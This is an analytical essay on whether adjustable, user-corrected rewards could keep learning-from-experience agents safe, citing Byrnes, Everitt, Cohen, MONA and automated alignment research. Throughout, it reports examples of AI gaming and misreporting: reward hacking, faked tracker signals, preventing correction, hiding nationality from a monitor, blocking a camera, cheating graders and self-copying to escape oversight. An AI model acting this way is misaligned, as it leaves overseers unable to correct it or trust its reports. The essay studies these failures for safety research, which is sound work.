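The network also still outputs a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to the 2021 article, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that agents should keep their objectives separate, partly because relying on a single number creates too great a risk of unsafe behaviour. In the fitness example, a reward of 0.68 alone doesn't show whether the user is sleeping well.

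### Why not just maximise satisfaction?

An agent rewarded only by the user's satisfaction, without any heart rates or step counts, would rarely get feedback. A user might give one rating a week, while a watch that records heart rate every minute takes 10,080 readings in the same time. In the two-level design, the agent learns from the readings, and the user's occasional ratings determine which readings matter. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of autonomous learning.

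In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that human feedback can also count as the agent's one overall reward. The combination of grounded signals is then an intrinsic reward, which the system builds because it is easier to learn from. So a person's judgement still sets the overall goal, even though they want AI to depend less on human data. The reward in the 2017 method was a prediction of what people would prefer, whereas here it comes from measurements that the system combines according to the user's feedback.

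Silver and colleagues had described something similar in nature. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but reproduction is too rare for an animal to learn much from it by trial and error. Animals learn instead from signals such as hunger, which evolution has shaped to serve reproduction. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because a taste for sugar was useful when people rarely found any, and evolution hasn't adjusted that taste for people who can get sugar easily.

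Engineers have been building nested searches of this kind for years. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2020, in which an upper level adjusts the weights on extra rewards so that the agent does better on the true one. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) splits the problem for robots with the chain rule from calculus:

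change in satisfaction per change in w = (change in satisfaction per change in behaviour) × (change in behaviour per change in w)

One part of that system analyses videos of the robot to determine how its behaviour should improve. The other determines how to change the reward to produce that improvement.

Newer systems use language models to write the reward function. The robotics system in *ROOT* (2026) writes a reward program, trains a policy on it, and has a video-interpreting model review the result. It records each change to the reward, along with the expected and actual effects, so that it can use both failures and successes to guide later attempts. In a simulated task, the *ERFSL* (2026) system needed no more than three searches to find weights that met the user's requirements, even after the researchers removed numerical hints from its instructions.

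These results make the outer search look practical when success is easy to check. A computer can compare a finished policy with a written requirement, discard it and train another. But a person who has a bad month on plan A can't get that month back, and may not know whether their tiredness came from the plan, a new baby or a cold. None of these experiments tests the part of the proposal that matters most for safety, where an agent acts in the world for months while a person's changing reactions correct its goal.

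### The claimed safety benefits

Silver and Sutton claim that learning from experience could make AI safer in three ways. An agent could adapt to changes in its environment and to people's distress, and people could correct its reward step by step. The time that physical experiments take could also slow AI's self-improvement.

Silver and Sutton argue that a program that stops learning after release may behave badly when a pandemic, a hardware fault or a scientific discovery changes the world around it. An experiential agent, which keeps learning, could notice the change and adjust, they say. It could also notice that its own behaviour was causing concern or distress, and stop.

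Experience alone can teach an agent to notice distress, but not to stop in response. A good salesman can tell when a customer is uncomfortable, and may use that knowledge to close the sale. The agent will change course only if distress lowers its reward, now or later. This benefit therefore depends on a reward function that already takes people's reactions into account, or on an outer search that soon makes it do so.

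Correcting the reward is therefore the most important of the three. Silver and Sutton write that people can often correct a misaligned reward function gradually, by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system or neglects long-term well-being.

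That comparison is fair, and it shows both how correction works and how it can go wrong. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set sales targets for its staff, and many employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Customers' complaints alone weren't enough to make the bank drop the targets. It did so in 2016, after the practice had gone on for years and regulators had just fined it.

Silver and Sutton suggest that AI that improves itself may face a "natural brake", because progress that depends on physical experience takes time. Nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, for example, even if an AI designed the drug.

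The need for physical experience would slow medicine much more than AI research, most of which consists of writing and running software. AlphaProof produced its 100 million proofs without a laboratory. Simulation can also replace some physical experience, and Silver's new company plans to test its agents in simulation. Sutton is more doubtful about simulators. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his Oak Lab co-founder argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If they are right, the need for physical experience would slow progress more, at least for agents that have to deal with the real world.

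### The risks they concede

Silver and Sutton expect job losses as well as higher productivity. They also acknowledge that agents acting on their own over long periods may increase the risks of AI, beyond the usual concerns about misuse.

Silver and Sutton's main worry about such agents is that people will have fewer chances to intervene. A chatbot's user can read each answer before acting on it. An agent that takes one action a minute for 90 days takes 129,600 actions, and checking each for ten seconds would take 360 hours. Nobody will check more than a small sample. Silver and Sutton conclude that such agents require "a high bar of trust and responsibility", but they don't say how anyone would know that an agent had reached it.

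Long-term goals also make feedback harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton want agents that can accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, as a good trainer does. If a user complains of sore muscles in the first week of a fitness plan, the plan may be sound or harmful, and the agent has to decide which. An agent that always gives in to complaints can't pursue long-term goals, but if it learns to discount complaints, the outer search becomes less able to correct it.

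They also concede that future systems may become harder to interpret as developers move away from human data and human ways of thinking, a move they recommend. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to discover more efficient ones, perhaps using continuous quantities in place of words. They point out that an agent that learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. Avoiding such mistakes is a real advantage. But fifteen months later Hassabis proposed that testers check whether frontier models reason in words people can read, and the kind of agent Silver and Sutton hope for might fail that check by design.

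Silver and Sutton admit that gradual correction comes with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". That is a high standard, and people manage to work together without meeting it. The admission would matter more if it extended to catastrophic failures, but they don't say whether it does.

### The paperclip answer, and how confident Silver is

Silver gave a fuller defence of the idea in the podcast episode that Google DeepMind published on 10 April 2025. The host, mathematician Hannah Fry, gave the example of wanting to be healthier. Silver agreed that a system could turn this goal into a combination of numbers and revise it as it went along. The system might start with her resting heart rate, then add a measure of anxiety after she complained that she cared about that too.

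Fry saw the problem at once. If the agent's goal is to lower her resting heart rate, the lowest possible rate is zero. Silver answered that people would have to supply feedback at the level of the overall goal, for instance by reporting that they were starting to feel uncomfortable. (With a heart rate of zero it would be too late to report anything, so the method depends on discomfort that comes well before the disaster.)

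He then applied the same answer to paperclips. He said that if a system's overall goal was to support human well-being, and it understood people's signals of distress and happiness, it would change course once it started making so many paperclips that people became distressed. It would switch to a different combination of signals, one that didn't lead to paving over the world.

According to the LessWrong transcript, he said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" and "We're not there yet", and he thought that making this kind of system safe would take "an enormous amount of research". He claimed only that some versions of the idea could address some of the alignment problems of earlier goal-directed systems, and might even be "more adaptive and therefore safer than what we have today".

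Silver's paperclip explanation is less cautious than the caveats. He said that the system *would* adapt, but he assumed that its overall goal was human well-being and that it could read people's distress correctly. Giving a system that goal is most of the alignment problem. In the paper, the top-level goal is user feedback, which is easier to measure than well-being but can differ from it, since a user may be pleased with an agent that is bad for them.

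Silver is far more confident that experiential agents are coming than that adjustable rewards will make them safe. The abstract for his November 2025 talk in Cambridge, *The Era of Experience*, described the transition as "inevitable". He was still listed as a Google DeepMind researcher at the time. In their paper, Silver and Sutton write that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks" and that it "may" bring important safety benefits. They call their mechanism for adjusting rewards a sketch of one approach that may work, and say there may be others. Neither gives a probability that it will work.

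In 2025, Silver considered user-adjustable rewards a promising research direction, with no guarantee of success. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who called Silver's signature on the extinction statement cheap talk, disputes even this. He argues in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the mechanism would not keep such agents under control.

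## Whether user feedback could correct a bad reward in time

Byrnes agrees with much of Silver and Sutton's paper. He too expects the most powerful future systems to be reinforcement learning agents that learn mainly from experience, and he has worked full-time for years on how to align them. But in his April 2025 critique, he argues that the adjustable reward would fail when people most needed it. He says nobody, himself included, yet knows what reward would make such an agent safe, though he thinks a solution probably exists.

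### Byrnes's three premises

His argument rests on three claims:

- A capable agent can game any reward that people currently know how to write.
- Choosing among rewards doesn't help if the agent can game all of them.
- An agent that plans well enough will treat correction as an obstacle and plan around it.

For the first claim, Byrnes uses Silver and Sutton's own examples. An agent with the goal "improve my fitness" could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker to raise the step count, or drug the user to lengthen their sleep. A much more powerful agent could force the user to exercise and stop anyone from switching it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could steal money to hire tutors, then bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent another signal to manipulate, since it can pressure the user into a good rating.

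He backs this up by challenging anyone to write down a reward function that he can't explain how to game. The challenge isn't a proof, though the 2022 mathematical result on hackable rewards gives him some general support. But a hackable reward may cause only minor harm, and the frightening examples also need an agent that can overpower people. So his claim is nearly certain for small faults, but whether it holds for catastrophic ones depends on what the agent can do by the time somebody corrects the reward.

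The second claim is about bi-level optimisation, the outer search that adjusts the reward to please the user. Byrnes finds the paper's description vague, but he pictures two buttons marked "good" and "bad", which train a small learning system to set the weights on perhaps 100 signals. He calls the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing among the settings doesn't help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour.

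The third claim explains why methods that work today might stop working. Developers now train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. They could use this method to fix the boat that drove in circles. But an agent that expects its programmers to interfere could prepare for that, just as people pack a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed. It could behave well while the programmers were watching and copy itself to another computer. Byrnes therefore expects the research to produce better and better products for quite a while and then to become dangerous rather suddenly. He thinks developers would train away any early warning signs and congratulate themselves on solving the problem.

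### A plan that no weights can remove

The fitness example can show how adjustment might fail and how people might fix it. In a new plan D, the agent fools the tracker while the user lies on the sofa. The tracker records 0.9 for heart, 0.9 for sleep and 1.0 for steps. The user's earlier complaints led to weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so plan D scores 0.92. Plan B, the honest plan those weights were meant to favour, scores only 0.68.

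Plan D beats plan B by 0.3 on heart, 0.1 on sleep and 0.5 on steps, so its lead is

0.3w₁ + 0.1w₂ + 0.5w₃

This can't be negative if every weight is zero or more. Plan D also beats plans A and C on every signal. It would win even if the reward were the lowest of the three signals, because its lowest is 0.9.

A negative weight can rule out plan D, but it also rewards the agent for reducing the user's walking. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4, plan B beats plan D by 0.38 to 0.32. But the agent would earn 0.58 if it could keep plan B's scores for heart and sleep and stop the user from walking at all.

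The user's ratings don't help the outer search either, because the agent chooses plan D and gets the same bad rating whichever non-negative weights the search tries.

Silver and Sutton have a good reply, because their reward function isn't limited to a fixed list of signals. Suppose it adds the user's own report of how fit they feel, which is 0.8 under plan B and 0.1 under plan D. If this report makes up a share v of the reward and the old formula makes up the rest, plan B wins when

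0.68(1 − v) + 0.8v > 0.92(1 − v) + 0.1v

That is true once v is above about 0.26. A user who spotted the trick could also tell the developer, who could add a signal that detects it.

The agent may then find a plan E that also improves the report, perhaps by persuading the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress. Byrnes cites a 2016 essay, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, for this pattern, in which the agent responds to each new rule by finding the closest trick that the rules still allow. But each extra signal makes a consistent fake more difficult, and at some point it may be easier for the agent to get the user to go for a walk than to fake all the signals. A weak agent reaches that point sooner than one that can fake almost anything.

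### The replies to Byrnes

Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered him there in a thread. In a long discussion in the comments under the critique, one commenter argued that reward hacking would hold companies back as well as endanger people. An agent that writes papers that look good but are wrong isn't much use as a researcher, the commenter reasoned, so developers might have to solve the problem before they could build extremely capable agents.

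Byrnes replied that a company could get round this with a reward button. A customer might ask an agent to make a billion dollars, wait until the money was in the bank, check how the agent had earned it, and only then press the button. If the customer later regretted pressing it, an "undo" option could reverse what the agent had learned. He thinks this would work well enough to make a lot of money but would not make the agent safe, because the agent would come to value the button and seize it once it could.

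The undo option is a clever addition to Silver and Sutton's scheme, but it restores only the agent. If the agent stole the billion dollars, undoing its changes would not return the money to the victims.

The commenter also argued that checking work is often much easier than doing it, which would help people supervise AI that does alignment research. Byrnes is less hopeful about supervising that kind of work. He points out that experts have disagreed about alignment for years, so plenty of them must have found wrong arguments convincing. An agent that earned its reward by convincing people could exploit this.

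Another commenter expected developers' fixes to work in every case they tested but fail in more extreme ones. In this view, the danger depended on how capable AI was when the fixes failed. If they failed early, companies would have to invest in alignment, and if they failed late, AI might already have done much of the alignment research. The dangerous case was in between, when AI could speed up AI research but couldn't yet do reliable work on alignment.

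Byrnes gives more credit to continual learning, which is central to Silver and Sutton's proposal. When an agent that is still learning does something new, it immediately learns what reward it gets, so the situation is no longer unfamiliar. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin would soon have learned to collect it if training had continued.

He makes two exceptions, for actions that nobody can reverse and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. An agent chooses among plans by estimating their future reward, and finds out the real reward only afterwards. If the plan was to copy itself to another computer, that is too late to prevent the copying. His example of avoidance is a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, and so never finds out how strongly their brain would reward taking it. Some alcoholics go further and change their own rewards to suit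 their values, by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. That is admirable in a person, but if an agent changed its own rewards, a programmer who relied on them to control it would lose that control.

### What correction needs

These arguments suggest four conditions for user feedback to correct a bad reward in time:

1. Somebody notices the fault.
2. People can repair the harm that the agent does before the correction.
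3. The reward changes, and the agent's behaviour with it, before any irreparable harm.
4. The agent doesn't interfere with the feedback or the correction.

Silver's answer about paperclips, that the system would change course once people became distressed, assumes all four.

A rough calculation shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance each week of noticing a fault, and the harm becomes irreparable after 13 weeks. The chance that the user misses the fault for all 13 weeks is 0.9¹³, or about 25 percent. If the agent's reassuring explanations reduce the weekly chance of noticing it to 1 percent, that chance rises to about 88 percent.

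More users would help a great deal if their agents all had the same fault. If each of 100 users has a 1 percent chance of noticing it in any given week, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will, and the developer could then fix it for everybody. But Silver and Sutton want the reward to adapt to each user, so the faults may differ. One user's agent may fake step counts while another's hides bad exam results, and a report about the first won't reveal the second.

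A user can recover from a bad month of fitness training, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release or be sure of deleting every copy of an agent that has spread to other people's computers. User feedback is therefore a much better safeguard for a fitness coach than for an agent that runs a biology laboratory.

### When an agent gains by interfering

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna showed in a 2021 article in the journal *Synthese* that whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward depends on which reward function it uses to judge its future.

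The fitness example without plan D shows the difference. In this version, the agent is following plan A with its original weights. It predicts that the user will complain after four weeks of a 12-week programme, and that the correction will make it switch to plan B.

An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will actually receive loses nothing from the correction, because it gets 0.68 a week before and after. But it would gain 0.32 a week if it could replace its reward function with one that always returned 1.

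An agent that judges the future by its present weights gains nothing by rigging its reward function, because that wouldn't improve the user's heart, sleep or steps. But plan B is worth only 0.58 a week by those weights, so the agent loses 0.1 a week for eight weeks if it is corrected. Even with no feelings about the user, it therefore gains by preventing the complaint.

Everitt and his co-authors also describe a safer agent, which judges the future by its present reward function and plans as if that function will never change. It has no reason to resist a correction or to bring one about. This is encouraging for Silver and Sutton's design, because its inner search treats the reward as fixed. But their agents are supposed to learn for months or years from one continuous stream of experience. If people keep changing the reward, an agent could learn to predict the changes and what leads to them,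 and it would then have a reason to influence them. Whether this happens depends on details of the learning algorithm that Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't specify.

Even the safer agent may still tamper with what goes into the reward function, as plan D does. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would. They imagine an agent that uses a camera to read a display showing a number for how well the world is going. Everything the agent has experienced fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the display or that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has a good reason to keep the paper there and stop people from removing it.

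Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent gives up little by running the experiment and has no built-in preference for the first hypothesis. Developers might be able to change either of these, so an agent won't necessarily tamper. But the argument does show that if an agent has never had the chance to fake its ratings, good past ratings are weak evidence of what it would do with that chance.

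### When nobody notices the fault

Correcting a bad reward requires someone to notice the bad behaviour, a requirement Google DeepMind researchers had studied a few months before Silver and Sutton's paper appeared. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy for reward hacking as "patching", in which people notice bad behaviour and change the reward. Silver and Sutton's outer search automates this. Patching fails if the overseer can't detect the bad behaviour, and AlphaGo had already shown that an agent can learn strategies that baffle experts.

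Their alternative is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest

reward now + expected future reward

while a MONA agent chooses the one with the highest

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. It has no incentive to set up a trick that would bring reward only several steps later.

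Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small experiments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. It received reward for writing correct tests and more reward for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method.

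In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same finances needed "careful consideration". The monitor found almost nothing, and the average penalty for mentioning nationality was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without using nationality,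 and swapping the nationalities barely affected its performance.

The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for every step, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. A MONA agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

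In all three cases, anyone looking only at the reward would have preferred the cheating agent. The loan result is the most worrying for Silver and Sutton, because the agent had learned to get past a monitor meant to catch it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. User complaints could likewise remove only the faults that users can see.

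In a further test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results instead of a forecast. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's final decision to score the first step, and the hidden signals came back. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens in the world. Silver and Sutton call that prejudgement and want agents to move away from it.

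Both sides have found a real problem. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make a discovery like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult, if not impossible, because no human overseer would have approved of it. MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as flattering the user. Feedback based on results may work better against flattery, and Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Liang and others that tackled it by showing human judges the simulated results of an AI's advice. A reasonable developer might therefore use grounded rewards where mistakes do little harm and people can see the results, and something like MONA where a hidden fault could be disastrous.

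Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they consider too weak to need it. Byrnes thinks it is too limiting to produce AGI, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that long-term goals are probably necessary. But he points out that researchers at the same company described incomprehensible strategies as a benefit in one paper and a danger in the other.

### When people know what to fix

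The best recent evidence that correction could work comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. This is also a kind of outer search, with the agents in place of the user.

For each kind of behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from a separate program. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. The program rejected any method that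 significantly reduced the model's general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions.

The methods reduced all ten failures, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

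In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65 percent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

So correction can be fast and cheap, even for a model a little stronger than the one correcting it, which is a serious point against the view that misbehaviour is hopelessly difficult to train away. But the experiment nearly guaranteed the four conditions in advance. People had already noticed the faults and built tests for them. The models were in a laboratory, where the researchers could throw away a bad one, and each attempt took half an hour. The small models could not interfere with the scoring program. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents would have nothing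 to work on if a failure was new or very rare, and that progress would be slower if a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for days.

They also found that improvements from training against a single test didn't carry over to other tests. For that, the agents had to improve results on three to five different tests of the same behaviour at once. A user who adjusts a reward with one kind of feedback, such as a weekly rating, would probably have the same problem.

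Chen and colleagues also found cheating by the AI researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated the tests, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed the agents' proposals. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

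### Google DeepMind's safety plan

Google DeepMind published its own technical plan for safe AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), in the same month as Silver and Sutton's paper. Legg is one of its 30 authors. Both groups expect AI to exceed human ability, and both think that learning with large amounts of computation will get it there. Shah and colleagues quote an essay by Sutton on the second point. They also found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030.

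They also agree with Silver about how an agent should treat an unhappy user. In their plan, developers could train a system to tell the user what it is doing, to check before any important, irreversible action, and to pause or act cautiously after unexpectedly negative feedback. The check before irreversible actions would be a valuable addition to Silver and Sutton's proposal.

But Shah and colleagues would rely much less on the user's reactions. To judge an answer that a person can't evaluate, they would have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. In case the training fails, they would also limit the AI's access and monitor it constantly, as if it were an employee who might be a spy. In one failure they imagine, which resembles plan E on the scale of a city, an AI planner is convinced that it knows best, so it invents polls in favour of its plan and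 hides complaints. More feedback from residents wouldn't help if the planner controlled what the officials saw.

The sharpest conflict is over what happens to an agent's goals as it learns. Shah and colleagues set aside "goal drift", in which a system's goals change because it has learned new concepts while in use. They thought this could wait because the systems of early 2025 were poor at such learning. Silver and Sutton propose agents that would learn this way for years.

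The plan also assumes that AI will keep developing within the current paradigm. Shah and colleagues write that if a new one replaced it, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider our approach". They define the paradigm broadly enough to include AlphaGo, so experiential agents would probably count as part of it. Silver's agents could therefore arrive without the paradigm change that would prompt this rethink, and still have the risk that the plan postponed.

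Shah and colleagues would answer that they expect to see such a risk coming. They assume that a given increase in computing power and research won't produce a large, sudden jump in AI's general abilities, so developers can test their methods on each generation and fix what fails. This contradicts Byrnes less than it seems to, because an agent's ability to plan could improve smoothly while its visible behaviour changed suddenly, once it was able to get away with misbehaving. Smooth progress helps only if developers measure an agent's ability to deceive people as well as the deception they catch.

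### From language models to agents trained from nothing

Most of these experiments used language models, which had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning began. The agents Silver and Sutton describe would depend on human writing much less, and an agent like AlphaZero would start with none.

The tendency to game a reward should carry over. The agent that blocked the camera and the boat that drove in circles were trained without any text, and both learned to game their rewards from just a faulty reward and enough practice.

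The reassuring results are less likely to carry over. Byrnes argues that language models usually seem kind because they imitate human writing, and most people have some real concern for others. Learning from a text in which somebody is considerate makes a language model more likely to write something considerate itself. An agent trained only on reward instead learns a fact about how people behave, and may copy them if that helps it get reward. Unless some reward makes it care about people, he expects it to be considerate only as long as that is useful.

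In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's score by mistake, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and kept hiding the information in its tone. They think it was inclined to avoid the subject before the experiment began. The result is a warning about language models, but it doesn't show how an agent without that inclination would behave.

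The mitigation results depend on human writing too. About 74 percent of the methods that Chen and colleagues studied used the small model's own answers as training material. This works because a model trained on so much human writing can already answer honestly some of the time, and further training can make it do so more often. An agent trained from scratch would first have to discover honest behavior, and its reward would have to favor that behavior.

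An agent that has never read anything would have to discover for itself that it can be monitored or shut down, and that tests can be cheated. Developers might see its first clumsy attempts to cheat or evade oversight and have time to respond. That advantage would shrink as the agent gained experience, and Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a great deal of it.

Their agents may also start from a language model and then learn from experience. More of the evidence would then apply, at least at first. A more direct test of the proposal would train an agent without human data and let it act long enough to learn that complaints change its reward. The researchers would then check whether complaints became rarer and whether the people who had complained were better off.

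## David Silver's company and the plan to test agents in simulation

In January 2026, Silver left Google DeepMind to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a company that could try this kind of experiment. It aims to build a "superlearner", an agent that learns entirely from its own experience, without human data. He argues that if such agents develop in a simulation, researchers can watch how they treat others.

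### The superlearner and its backers

George Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up the company in November 2025 and later became an adviser, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). On 27 April 2026 Ineffable announced that it had raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, usually a start-up's first and smallest round of investment. Muvija M reported for Reuters that it was Europe's largest seed round to date and valued the company at $5.1 billion.

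The American venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round. Google and the chip designer Nvidia also invested, as did the British government, through its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, also lists the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, as an investor. Sovereign AI is also offering the company visas and access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026).

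Google is a supplier to Ineffable as well as an investor. In June its cloud business agreed to provide Ineffable with one of its largest clusters of a new type of Nvidia chip. The announcement, PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), describes a system that would begin with elementary motor skills and go on to "rediscover and then transcend" inventions such as language, science and mathematics. Ineffable says this breakthrough would be comparable in size to Darwin's.

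Huang and Lin, the Sequoia partners behind the investment, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent will have no pre-training and nothing to imitate, and will learn in "a world built to teach it". As evidence, they cite AlphaGo, whose Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 when Silver's team removed human games from its training. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings to compare strength, and with a gap of 1,300 points, the stronger program should win roughly 1,800 games for each one it loses.

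Go has rules and a way to score the result, but no such rules exist for a world in which an agent could invent language. Ineffable would have to build that world and give the agent someone to talk to. Wojciech Czarnecki, who was hired in September and will oversee the science team, has especially relevant experience. At Google DeepMind, he worked on agents that learn to cooperate or compete, including teams that played capture the flag in a video game.

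He was one of six people who joined with the title of cofounder. Chris Apps, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh also came from Google DeepMind. Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, has used AI to discover new learning algorithms, and Kahn infers that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research. If so, the company would be working towards the self-improving systems that Hassabis lists among the dangers. None of the roles Kahn describes is specifically about safety.

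### What Silver and his investors say about safety

Silver made his safety argument in an interview with WIRED in April 2026. He said that because the agents would develop in simulation, researchers could see how they behaved towards other agents, including less intelligent ones. Less intelligent agents are a good test, because people would be in their position if the company succeeded.

His investors also offer assurances about safety. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) says, under the heading "Building this, safely", that Silver has thought carefully about what it means to release powerful systems. It doesn't describe any test he would run or any result that would make him stop. In Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, another investor says the firm "pushed hard on governance" and liked his answers, but doesn't report them. Both firms had just bought shares in the company, so they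 had a reason to praise its founder. They may well be right about his character, but he would still need a way to find out what an agent has learned.

Ineffable appears not to have published a safety policy by early December 2026. The Google Cloud announcement doesn't mention safety, and Sovereign AI's statement mentions no safety condition on the public money. In November, Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* listed three openings at the company, in research, on its computing platform and on simulated universes. The listings are weak evidence of a lack of safety work, since a firm with 50 people or fewer may do such work under any job title. DeepMind was nearly 14 years old when it published its Frontier Safety Framework, but Ineffable, unlike DeepMind, started with a billion dollars and a plan to go straight to superintelligence.

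### From a user's complaints to a researcher's observations

In Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal, the safeguard was that users could complain and the system would then adjust the agent's reward. In the WIRED interview, the safeguard was a researcher who watches the agent in an artificial world. This is an improvement in one respect, because researchers can undo a disaster in a simulation by restarting it.

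The change also removes the grounded rewards that made the 2025 proposal attractive. A simulated world without people has no heart rates or exam results to measure, so Ineffable's researchers would have to invent a reward and hope it produced an agent acceptable to people. The public announcements don't describe that reward.

Silver and Sutton's "natural brake" on self-improvement would also be weaker, because a simulation can run as fast as its computers allow. At 1,000 times normal speed, an agent could get a year of simulated experience in under nine hours.

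The two safeguards are compatible. Ineffable could train agents in simulation, discard those that behaved badly and let users adjust the rewards of the rest. But so far Silver has argued for the safeguards separately, first for one as a Google DeepMind researcher and then for the other as the head of a company with investors.

### What the observations could show

If an agent torments weaker agents in a simulation, its makers have learned something important and shouldn't release it. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a selfish agent may also have reasons to be nice.

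Suppose that a strong agent and a weak one share a simulated valley, where the weak one grows food. Each day the strong agent can trade for food and earn a reward of 3, or take everything and earn 5. If it steals, the weak agent hides its crops from then on, and the strong agent gets only 1 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are

trading every day: 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

stealing on the first day: 5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14

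The strong agent trades peacefully, even though its reward gives no weight to its neighbour's welfare. A researcher could watch for years without seeing a theft.

Now suppose it learns how to find hidden crops. It can take 5 every day, for a total of 50, so it starts stealing. Its reward function and its attitude to the neighbour haven't changed.

The researchers could add the neighbour's welfare to the reward. Suppose the weak agent keeps 2 a day when they trade and nothing when it is robbed, and the strong agent's reward includes a times that amount. Trading then gives the strong agent a higher reward than daily theft when 3 + 2a > 5, so a has to be more than 1. If a better opportunity later made theft worth 50 a day, a would have to be more than 23.5. An agent may therefore give others' welfare enough weight to avoid theft throughout its simulation, but too little to avoid it outside,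 where theft could bring a larger reward.

The ability to run exactly these experiments is also the best argument for Silver's plan. Researchers could make kindness a disadvantage for the strong agent, remove the weak agents' means of retaliation, and gradually increase the strong agent's abilities to see when its behaviour changed. They could repeat each run a thousand times with one detail changed. Nobody could safely do this with a superintelligence and real people. Researchers would learn much less from casually observing agents that happen to get along.

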